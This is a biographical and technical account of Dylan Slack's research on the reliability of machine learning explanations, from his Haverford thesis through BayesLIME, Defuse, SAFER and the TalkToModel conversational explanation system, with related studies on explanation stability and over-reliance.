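# Dylan Slack: education, research on explaining machine learning models, and career

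## Haverford College and first research with Sorelle Friedler, 2015–2019

Dylan Slack is a machine learning researcher whose best-known work shows that popular methods for explaining a model's predictions can be unreliable. He has also developed ways to measure how uncertain these explanations are and to deliver them in conversation. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, and as of April 2024 described himself as a research scientist at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

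### What it means to explain a prediction

A bank could have a computer screen loan applications with a short rule, such as refusing anyone who missed a payment in the past year unless their income is above $60,000. A refused applicant can read that rule, check that the bank applied it correctly and work out what would have changed the result. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a model this simple is the model itself.

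The bank may get more accurate predictions from a model that combines hundreds of inputs through thousands of learned numbers. Such a model is called a black box because the bank's staff can see what goes in and what comes out, but no one can follow the steps in between. When an applicant asks why the bank refused her, the staff can use a post hoc explanation, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces after the model is trained. This is often a feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as income or length of employment, a number for its influence on that prediction.

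LIME and SHAP are two widely used ways of computing attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method makes many altered copies of one applicant's application, called perturbations, for example with the missed payment removed. It runs each copy through the black box, records the result and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results, using a limited number of features. This produces a short list of features with weights. For example, a missed payment and a low income might count against approval, and eight years in the same job might count in favor. The linear model only has to match the black box for applications similar to this one, so the next applicant's list may look quite different.

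Ribeiro and colleagues gave a good example of why such a list is useful. Their classifier sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data not used in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. Suppose the bank's model gives applicants an average approval score of 60% and gives this applicant 25%, and only two features matter. SHAP divides the 35-point difference between those features. If the missed payment is considered first, the expected score drops from 60 to 45, and the low income then lowers it to 25. If income is considered first, the score drops from 60 to 50, and the missed payment then lowers it to 25. SHAP averages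 each feature's effect over the two orders, so the missed payment gets −20 points and income gets −15, which add up to the full difference.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must sum to the model's output, a feature absent from the input must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. SHAP software therefore estimates them, commonly by assuming that features vary independently.

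In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that supervisors generally expect financial firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities. They also warn that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. Slack's doctoral work on unreliable explanations is relevant to that warning. One of his doctoral advisors, Sameer Singh, co-invented the explanation technique LIME.

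### Haverford and the senior thesis

Slack entered Haverford College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, in 2015. His advisor was Sorelle Friedler, then an assistant professor, who had previously been a software engineer at Google. According to Slack's CV, he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science with high honors in 2019 and spent two summers as an analyst at finance firms, ValueAct Capital in 2017 and DBO Partners in 2018.

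Friedler (2025) describes her field as the fairness, accountability and transparency of machine learning, in settings from criminal justice to materials discovery. Slack's early papers fall almost entirely within it. Friedler co-wrote papers in 2020 and 2021 on the limits of Shapley values as explanations, at about the same time as Slack, her former student, was examining the weaknesses of the same family of methods. From July 2021 to December 2022, she worked on data and democracy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

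In June 2019 Slack discussed his thesis in *What They Learned*, Haverford College's series on graduates' research. He said that he and Friedler were both interested in "how machine learning models can better interface with people", meaning how usable the models are and how well people can understand the reasons for the models' decisions.

The thesis, "Expert Assisted Transfer Reinforcement Learning", concerned models that learn by trial and error, and how training a model in one environment can help performance in another. Slack proposed having a human expert interpret the transferred knowledge and edit it to fit the new environment. He tried the method on a couple of toy scenarios, found that it worked pretty well, and called the work exploratory. He also thought that machine learning methods mostly make no use of expert advice, and that researchers should do more to include it.

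### Can people follow a simple model?

Four months before that interview, Slack, Friedler and two co-authors had released *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). The study tested, on a much smaller scale, whether people can follow a model at all, which an expert must be able to do before editing one. Researchers often call decision trees and logistic regression interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable, but they seldom test this claim on human subjects. The study tested it with 1,000 people recruited online.

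Slack and colleagues tested two abilities. Simulatability is a person's ability to run the model by hand on a given input and get the right output. "What if" local explainability is the ability to say correctly what the model would output after a small change to that input. They give the example of a defense attorney whose client has received a risk score from a machine. The attorney may want to verify the calculation and also argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were different. They count a model as locally interpretable only if people have both abilities.

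Each participant saw three models in random order. The decision tree was a flow chart of yes/no questions. For logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results, converting the total into a number between 0 and 1, and answering yes if it exceeded 0.5. The neural network had a single hidden layer of three nodes and used the same worksheet for each node, with one page per layer. For the "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but got no blanks for redoing them.

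The data were synthetic, with two, three or five unnamed inputs, so that participants could not draw on outside knowledge. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that random guessing, or assuming that the small change made no difference, would be right half the time on each question. They analyzed answers from the 930 participants who passed a basic addition check and said they had made a full effort.

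| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did better than guessing on every task except the "what if" question for the neural network, where their 54% accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from chance. By the study's definition, decision trees and logistic regression are therefore locally interpretable and neural networks are not, which matches the common belief. Participants also did better with decision trees than with logistic regression on both tasks. The study found no evidence that logistic regression is easier to run by hand than a small neural network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

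The bar is low, since a model passes if people do better than chance. Guessing would get both questions right about a quarter of the time, and fewer than half of the participants got both right for logistic regression, which the study classes as interpretable. Slack and colleagues present the tasks as a lower bound: if people cannot do them for a model even in this simplified setting, the model should not be called interpretable, but passing shows rather little about whether people would understand it in a courtroom or a bank.

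The study also aimed to find a number that could stand in for a user study. Slack and colleagues proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. They rewrote the prediction code of a standard software library in plain Python and counted every arithmetic step and true/false test. In one example tree, an input that reached its answer at a depth of five took 17 operations, and an input that went ten levels deep took 32. Because the count can differ between inputs to the same model, it is suited to measuring how hard a particular prediction is to follow.

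Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that participants would take longer and be less accurate on models with more operations. Participants did take longer across the tasks, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with operation count only for decision trees. The logistic regression models and neural networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so the data cannot separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but model type could also explain those failures.

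The study also had smaller problems. A survey error cut off participants who received two of the eight inputs for one set of decision trees, so the analysis excluded those inputs. Some participants may not have understood the worksheets. The results are also specific to these worksheet layouts, and a better design might have changed the ranking of logistic regression and neural networks.

### Learning fairly from few examples

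Slack's other main project with Friedler was about fairness, and they worked on it with Emile Givental, another Haverford undergraduate. They released the paper, *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* (Slack, Friedler and Givental, 2019), in August 2019, as Slack was moving to Irvine, and it appeared at a conference in Barcelona in January 2020. The paper begins with tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A developer may tune such a tool to treat groups fairly on one region's data, and a court elsewhere may then adopt it. Small differences between the populations can make the tool unfair there, and the court may have only a handful of its own cases to retrain it on.

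Their main measure of fairness is demographic parity, calculated by dividing the rate at which the protected group receives the favorable outcome by the rate for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and by a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is unfair.

The first of their two methods, Fairness Warnings, is for a court with no training data. It shifts the averages of the original data in thousands of random ways, records when the model's fairness falls below the threshold, and fits a small points table that predicts those failures. For a model trained on defendants from Broward County, Florida, the table had two rows. Each extra prior offense in the local average adds 20 points, each extra year of average age subtracts 2, and a total below −1 triggers a warning. A district whose defendants are on average three years older, with the same number of priors, scores −6 and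 so triggers a warning. The table predicted the failures with 88% accuracy. Real populations differ in more than their averages, so Slack and colleagues tell users never to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a model is fair.

Fair-MAML is for the court with a few cases. It builds on MAML, an existing method of meta-learning, which means training a model across many related tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Slack and colleagues compare the result to a base camp from which a climber can soon reach any of several nearby peaks. Training works in two nested steps. From the current settings θ, the method takes K examples from one task and makes a trial adjustment:

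θ′ = θ − α∇[L(θ) + γR(θ)]

Here L measures prediction error, R is a penalty for unfairness, γ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy, and α is the step size. The method then scores the adjusted settings θ′ on K new examples from the same task, again using error plus unfairness. After doing this for a batch of tasks, it changes the original θ to improve those scores. The goal is a starting point that becomes accurate and fair after one small adjustment, even if it is neither beforehand.

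For demographic parity, R is 1 minus the average probability of a favorable outcome that the model gives to members of the protected group. R is quick to compute, which matters because the method recalculates it constantly. It also reflects a value judgment that Slack and colleagues state openly, which is to raise the protected group's rate and leave the other group's alone. Because the formula omits the other group's rate, the penalty promotes parity only indirectly, and a large γ could in principle push the protected group's rate above the other group's.

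The main test used crime and demographic data on American communities, with each state as a separate task. The model predicted whether a community was in the more violent half of its state. The protected communities were those where African Americans were the largest or second-largest group. Slack and colleagues trained on 25 states and held out five. With only 10 communities from a new state and one round of adjustment, Fair-MAML gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an ordinary neural network with the same fairness penalty. It also beat LAFTR, an earlier method for transferring fair models, which produced nothing useful from 10 examples and needed 30 examples and 100 rounds for reasonable results. With 50 examples, the two methods performed about equally.

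The comparison is slightly unfair because LAFTR's designers never meant it for such small samples, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. A more practical concern is whether enough related tasks would be available. Fair-MAML had 25 states to learn from, and the experiments don't show how well it would do with three or four. Later in 2019, Slack, Friedler and Givental described the method again in a short paper, *Fair Meta-Learning*, and noted that there was little research on training fair models with very small amounts of data.

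Slack had told the college that he would spend the summer of 2019 on chemical-reaction exploration. He is listed as a Haverford author on a later paper from Friedler's materials group, *Active meta-learning for predicting and selecting perovskite crystallization experiments* (Shekar, Nicholas and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same kind of meta-learning to growing crystals of perovskite, a promising material for solar cells. The group trained models on 1,870 past reactions and then tested them on four new chemical systems in the laboratory. Of the 72 experiments that the meta-learning method picked as likely successes, 41 grew large crystals, compared with 17 of 72 for the better of two conventional methods.

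## Doctoral research at UC Irvine on the reliability of explanations, 2019–2021

Slack began his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 2019. His advisor was Sameer Singh, a co-inventor of LIME, who also chaired his dissertation committee. In his dissertation, *Robust Interactions with Machine Learning Models*, Slack (2023) thanks Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard as his "co-advisor". Lakkaraju was a new professor the year Slack started, and Singh suggested that they all work on a project together. She sat on the dissertation committee, and Slack's CV lists both her and Singh as advisors.

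Sophie Hilgard, then at Harvard, co-wrote each of their main papers about post hoc explanations in 2020 and 2021 with the three of them. A fellowship from the Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computer science institute, supported Slack. He dates it to 2020–2022 in his dissertation and describes it in his CV as full funding for his PhD.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) showed that someone can build a model that discriminates by race or gender while its LIME and SHAP explanations make it look fair. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that a model can also be built so that its unfairness doesn't appear in counterfactual explanations, which show a person what small change would have produced a different decision.

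Explanations can also fail without any attempt to deceive. Slack's dissertation distinguishes instability, where a tiny change to the input produces a very different explanation, from inconsistency, where rerunning the method on the same input does. He discussed both problems in his 2022 talks. In *Exposing Shortcomings and Improving the Reliability of Machine Learning Explanations* (2022), a January seminar at Irvine, he called them and manipulation critical drawbacks in a field where doctors and lawyers need to trust a model before adopting it. In *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (2022), a talk at Imperial College London, he added that people have trouble recognizing a good explanation, which leaves it "unclear when to trust explanations". He still thought explanations could help people decide whether to trust a model, and that measuring the uncertainty of explanations would solve some of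 the problems.

### Putting an interval around an explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) aimed to measure that uncertainty in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. They give the example of one defendant from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. LIME's feature weights for this person with 100 perturbations contradicted its weights with 2,000, and its output did not show the user that the smaller run was unreliable.

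LIME finds its weights by weighted linear regression. Let f(z) be the black box's output on perturbation z, φ the list of feature weights, and π(z) the closeness of z to the original input. LIME looks for the φ that minimizes this sum over all the perturbations:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − φ·z]²

Each term is the squared difference between the black box's prediction and the linear model's, weighted by closeness to the input being explained. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, solves the same regression with a different π, chosen so that the linear model's coefficients estimate Shapley values.

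The Bayesian version treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. It assumes that

f(z) = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

The error ε follows a bell curve around zero, and the curve is wider for distant perturbations, so a poor fit there matters less. Before any data come in, the method assumes that the weights are probably near zero, φ ~ N(0, σ²I), and almost nothing about σ². These choices give the updated distribution of the weights an exact formula, so it takes little computation. Its center equals the LIME or KernelSHAP estimate from the same perturbations. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP keep these original attributions and add a credible interval to each one, such as a range that contains the weight with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

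The method separates two kinds of uncertainty. Feature importance uncertainty is uncertainty about each weight that comes from using a limited number of perturbations, and it shrinks toward zero as that number grows. Error uncertainty concerns the mismatch between the linear model and the black box near the input, and more perturbations cannot remove it. Slack and colleagues score an explanation by the probability density of zero error, P(ε = 0), which is higher when the linear model fits well.

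LIME leaves its user to guess how many perturbations to run, so they also derived an estimate. The user runs a starting batch of S perturbations and chooses W, the acceptable distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The number of additional perturbations is then

G = 4s² / [π̄ (W/c)²] − S

where s² is the weighted squared error of the first fit, π̄ is the average closeness of the starting batch, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

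Because W is squared, halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many perturbations. Suppose the bank's staff run 200 perturbations and get a weight of −0.32 for the missed payment and −0.18 for the low income, each ±0.20. The intervals overlap heavily, so the staff can't tell which feature counted more. Intervals of ±0.05 would separate them, but making the intervals four times narrower takes 16 times as many perturbations. That is 3,200 in total, or 3,000 more than the staff have already run.

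On images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest of six targets and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones, so no single default would suit every image. When Slack and colleagues used the estimated number, the intervals were close to the target widths.

Every perturbation requires another run of the black box, which is slow for a large neural network. Focused sampling reduces the number of runs. After the starting batch, it generates a pool of candidate perturbations and uses the current explanation to calculate how uncertain its prediction is for each. It draws a batch that favors the most uncertain candidates, runs only those through the black box, refits the explanation and repeats. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, explanations settled within a couple of hundred runs, compared with over 1,000 for ordinary random sampling. Slack and colleagues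 describe the speedup more cautiously, as up to a factor of two.

### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the weight computed from 10,000. Across criminal records, loan applications and several classes of images, BayesLIME's intervals contained that weight 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. BayesSHAP's intervals were a little too narrow on the criminal records (87.9%) and loan applications (89.6%), the data most like what a court or bank would use.

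The Bayesian versions were also 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. The gain was significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on the loan applications. Most of the improvement probably comes from focused sampling, because only the Bayesian versions used it and their weights would match the originals' on identical perturbations.

In a final experiment, Slack and colleagues masked the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important, then asked 31 students and researchers with computer science backgrounds to read the digits. Masks based on a better explanation should hide more informative parts and cause more mistakes. For each of 15 images, the team used the LIME explanation with the best fidelity score and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0). People misread 25.7% of the digits with LIME's masks and 30.7% with BayesLIME's,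 a small but statistically significant difference. This supports using P(ε = 0) to choose explanations, but it does not show whether people make better decisions when they can see the intervals.

A narrow interval means that more perturbations would barely change the estimated weight, but that weight may still describe the model badly. Suppose the bank's model scores an applicant highest for the $20,000 loan she asked for, and lower for any larger or smaller amount. The best straight line through that peak is flat. With enough perturbations, BayesLIME would give the loan amount a weight near zero and a very narrow interval, even though the amount strongly affects the score. The error uncertainty would stay high, so a user who checked both measures could spot the problem.

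Slack and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that their method is probably as open to manipulation as LIME and SHAP if it uses the same perturbations. Their calibration test cannot detect either problem because its reference values come from the same kind of linear fit.

In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) keep the Bayesian model but change the sampling. They object that focused sampling is a heuristic that ignores how close a candidate perturbation is to the input. Their method, EAGLE, multiplies each candidate's uncertainty by its closeness. They prove that this selects the perturbation expected to most reduce uncertainty about the feature weights, and they report more reproducible explanations than BayesLIME's on tabular and image data.

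### Amazon Web Services, 2020

From June to September 2020, Slack was an applied scientist intern at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. He worked remotely with Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Nathalie Rauschmayr, and his CV lists a patent application by the three of them on automatically diagnosing and correcting model failures. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes a method for finding errors in an image classifier that its test set does not reveal.

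Defuse uses a second neural network that compresses each training image into 10 or 15 numbers and can rebuild an image from them. The method adds a little random noise to the numbers, builds a new image from them and keeps it if the classifier's answer differs from the original's correct label. It then groups similar failures, such as skinny sixes that the classifier mistook for ones. People check a sample from each group and, if the classifier is wrong on most of it, give the whole group one correct label. The classifier then trains further on the original data plus these failures.

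| Classifier | Error groups found | Accuracy on error groups | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Further training on individual failures, without the grouping, raised accuracy on the error groups to only 58.3% for digits and 65.4% for house numbers. Among the traffic signs, the classifier had mistaken certain 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs, which could be a serious error in a car. Correcting the traffic sign errors raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 1.3% to 2.3%. The images in the error groups are synthetic, so the results don't show how often these mistakes would happen on a real road. For digits and house numbers, human labelers agreed less about these images than about the others, which suggests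 that some were ambiguous.

Slack's internship also contributed to a study of text classifiers. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations depend on chance differences in training. The researchers used financial headlines, sentences from movie reviews, full movie reviews and biographies, and built classifiers on top of four pretrained language models, including BERT. For each combination of dataset and language model, they trained a second copy with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top. The two copies agreed on the vast majority of predictions.

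For texts on which the copies agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the quarter of the words that each explanation ranked highest. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. Then they compared the trained classifier with an untrained one, whose top layers still had random values. These are the averages over all 16 combinations:

| Explanation method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between trained and untrained |
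|---|---|---|
| Vanilla saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65% means that about four in five of the top words match, so the trained copies' explanations do not differ wildly. The comparison with the untrained classifier is more worrying. Vanilla saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Their top words overlapped almost as much with those for an untrained classifier as with those for an equally good trained one, so much of what they highlight may have little to do with the task. KernelSHAP did far better on this comparison. But some overlap is expected, because the untrained classifier kept its pretrained language model.

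Zafar and colleagues also examined a common way to grade explanations, which counts how many of the highest-ranked words must be removed, one by one, before the prediction changes. KernelSHAP scored best. But the explanation methods beat random rankings even on untrained classifiers, so a good score is weak evidence that an explanation reflects what a model has learned. Redundancy in language may be one cause of the disagreements between trained copies, since any one of several words of praise in a review can support the same prediction.

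### Repair the explanation or replace the model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in courts and hospitals, people should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She says a post hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could discard the black box and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

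An explanation can mislead even if it reproduces a model's predictions. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because all three are correlated, an explanation based on race could match many of the model's predictions but give a judge a false account of how it works.

Rudin also argues that understandable models need not be less accurate. She finds that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as the commercial COMPAS tool, which needs more than 130 inputs.

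Some of the reasons for repairing post hoc methods are practical. Slack and colleagues point out that black boxes are often more flexible, more accurate and easier to use. LIME and SHAP only need to query a model, so an outsider can use them to examine a system that its owner does not intend to replace. Rudin concedes that companies profit from keeping models secret, and thinks only policy can change this.

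Imperfect explanations can also help developers find mistakes. In his Imperial College talk, Slack described a classifier meant to distinguish birds from dogs. An explanation revealed that it was detecting a couch instead. A developer can test a suspicion like that on new photographs. Even simple models are not always easy to follow. In Slack's 2019 study, many participants struggled with a small logistic regression.

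BayesLIME addresses only part of Rudin's objection. It shows how much of an explanation could be sampling noise, but her main complaint is that explanations can misdescribe a model no matter how many samples they use. Her argument is strongest for data like the criminal records and loan applications in Slack's experiments, and weaker for images, where she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define.

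### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find LIME and SHAP unstable, but how unstable they are depends on the method and on what changes between runs. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both on a neural network. Their average robustness scores were below 0.50, the study's threshold for high instability, and well below those of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, so the researchers left LIME and SHAP out of their combined explanations.

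Other results are more favorable to SHAP. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. SHAP's rankings were generally more stable than LIME's, and on two datasets its attributions were practically identical in every run. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP on census data, but the three most important features usually stayed the same between runs with either method.

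Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) got more alarming results in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. SHAP replaces the features it treats as absent with values from a background sample, and the researchers drew a new sample of 100 records for each run. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature for the same applicant differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

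The attributions changed little in size, and Hwang and colleagues think the rankings shifted because several features had nearly equal importance. They note that Slack's evaluation of the Bayesian methods did not cover disagreements about rank. Users could at least tell from overlapping credible intervals that a ranking is doubtful, provided the intervals reflect the choice of background sample.

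Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one experiment with 50 models trained on the same data from different random seeds, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP explain one trained model at a time, so their intervals do not include variation from retraining.

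## Conversational explanations, language models and the dissertation, 2021–2023

In 2021 Slack interned at Google AI, where he worked with Nevan Wichers, Yinlam Chow and Bo Dai. Their project returned to the subject of his senior thesis, how a program that learns by trial and error can reuse earlier experience on a new task. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) added the goal of learning safely. A household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast iron pot, and it is hard to list every way of mishandling a pot. Their robot therefore learned what is unsafe from recordings of past attempts, each labeled for success and for safety violations.

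Earlier methods learned skills only from the good recordings. Slack and colleagues found that this can backfire, because a model that has never seen unsafe actions may rate them as likely ones to take. SAFER trains on good and bad recordings together. From the last few camera images it infers a summary of the current dangers, c, and training then tries to increase

log p(a | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c)

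where s is the current image, p is the probability that the model gives an action, and λ sets how strongly training discourages unsafe actions. On a new task, the robot chooses among the learned skills instead of trying raw movements.

The test tasks imitated the board game Operation, in which players lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. Across six tasks, SAFER succeeded 21% to 89% of the time, and the best alternative on each task succeeded 5% to 34% of the time. SAFER also had the fewest safety violations on all six, though on two the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On one task, the arm still touched the container about 1,700 times in 50,000 steps. The method needs recordings of failures, which may not exist for the most dangerous jobs.

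### What practitioners wanted from explanations

Slack's earlier work on explanations concerned whether they are correct. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), with Slack and Lakkaraju as equal first authors, examined what users found missing from explanations. The team interviewed 26 practitioners for 30 minutes each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used models to diagnose disease, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods like LIME and SHAP in their work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method.

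All 26 interviewees liked getting some understanding of a complex model, but 25 disliked being unable to converse with an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. One said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation". When asked what else they needed, 24 brought up some form of dialogue before the interviewers did. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis.

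Most of them also wanted such a system to spare them from writing commands (24 of 26), describe the accuracy of its explanations (24), remember the conversation (23) and answer in real time (21). Seventeen wanted it to choose the explanation method for them.

The interviewees already used explanations regularly, so their answers may not apply to a loan applicant or a nurse. They were also describing a system they had not tried, so the interviews are good evidence that existing tools frustrated them but weaker evidence that conversation would fix this.

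Lakkaraju and colleagues thought it was difficult to choose how the system should reply. A large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text, can reply flexibly but may get facts wrong. Scripted replies are safer but take a lot of work to write and can make a long conversation stiff.

### One question's path through TalkToModel

Later in 2022 the group released a working system, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022). The system works with any model that classifies rows of a table, such as records of patients or loan applicants. For example, a nurse with a model that predicts diabetes could ask the system how important body mass index is to the model's predictions for patients over 30.

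A language model first translates her question into a formal command, built from about two dozen operations. As an illustration in simplified notation, her question might become:

filter(patients, age, 30, greater than) and important(patients, BMI)

The first operation selects the patients over 30, and the second finds where BMI ranks among the features that drive their predictions.

The translator is T5, a fairly small language model that Slack and colleagues trained further on pairs of questions and commands. Software generates 20,000 to 40,000 of these pairs by filling templates with the dataset's own feature names, so a hospital would not have to write them by hand. As T5 writes a command, the system blocks any output that would break the command language's rules, so the command will be grammatical but may still be the wrong one.

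To measure how often that happens, the team wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid people online to rephrase them. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right command for 77% of the questions about diabetes, 66% about criminal records and 64% about credit. When a question needed a combination of operations not in the training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. Slack and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy. That seems generous, although an inexact command can sometimes still return the right answer.

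The system then has to explain the predictions. It computes several candidate explanations, one with KernelSHAP and four with LIME, using a different setting each time for how heavily LIME favors nearby perturbations. To choose among them, it adds a little random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's prediction moves:

Fudge(m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + ε ⊙ m)|

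Here f(x) is the predicted probability for patient x, ε is random noise, drawn afresh in each of N = 10,000 rounds, and m is a list of ones and zeros that restricts the noise to the chosen features. The system computes this for the top feature, then for the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds the results. Suppose one explanation puts glucose first and another puts age first. If noise in glucose moves the predicted risk by 6 percentage points on average and noise in age moves it by 2, the explanation that puts glucose first has the higher total so far. When two totals are nearly equal, the system picks the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly. The selected explanation is only the best of five, so it could still be poor.

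Finally, the system puts the results into a scripted reply. In the sample conversation that Slack and colleagues published, the system described BMI as highly important for patients over 30. Its average rank was 2.86 out of eight features, with a 95% interval of 2.685 to 3.035. The user then asked which two features mattered more "for these people". The system used an operation that looks up the last filter to limit its answer to patients over 30, and named glucose and pedigree function, a score based on family history.

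Scripts prevent the system from inventing results. The replies also repeat which patients they cover, so the nurse can notice a mistranslation. But the sample replies do not include the score used to choose the explanation, and the interval covers only the average rank. The system therefore only partly met the practitioners' wish to know how accurate an explanation is.

### The user study

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool in which users click through tabs and charts. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool, in random order. One question was whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could also answer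 that they were unable to tell.

| Group and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 49% right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. Among the healthcare workers, 82% found the conversation easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future, compared with only 7 of the 13 professionals. One of the professionals said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

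These are large gains, but nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, people had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. Much of TalkToModel's advantage may therefore be that people don't have to navigate a complicated screen, and a better-designed dashboard might close some of the gap. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023.

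### Conversation and over-reliance

All ten questions had correct answers that the software could supply. A doctor or loan officer has the harder problem of deciding whether the model is right about a particular patient or applicant. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a task closer to this. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then revise their decision. One group saw only the advice, and the other four also had a dashboard or one of three chat assistants to explain it.

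| Explanation tool | Final accuracy | Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with buttons, focused on the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat powered by GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last column measures over-reliance. People who used any of the explanation tools gave up correct answers far more often than people who saw only the advice. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard, but the two chats with buttons were not, so the experiment does not show that conversation in itself increases over-reliance. Users of the GPT-4 chat also did worst at naming the features that SHAP ranked as important. None of the differences in final accuracy were statistically significant.

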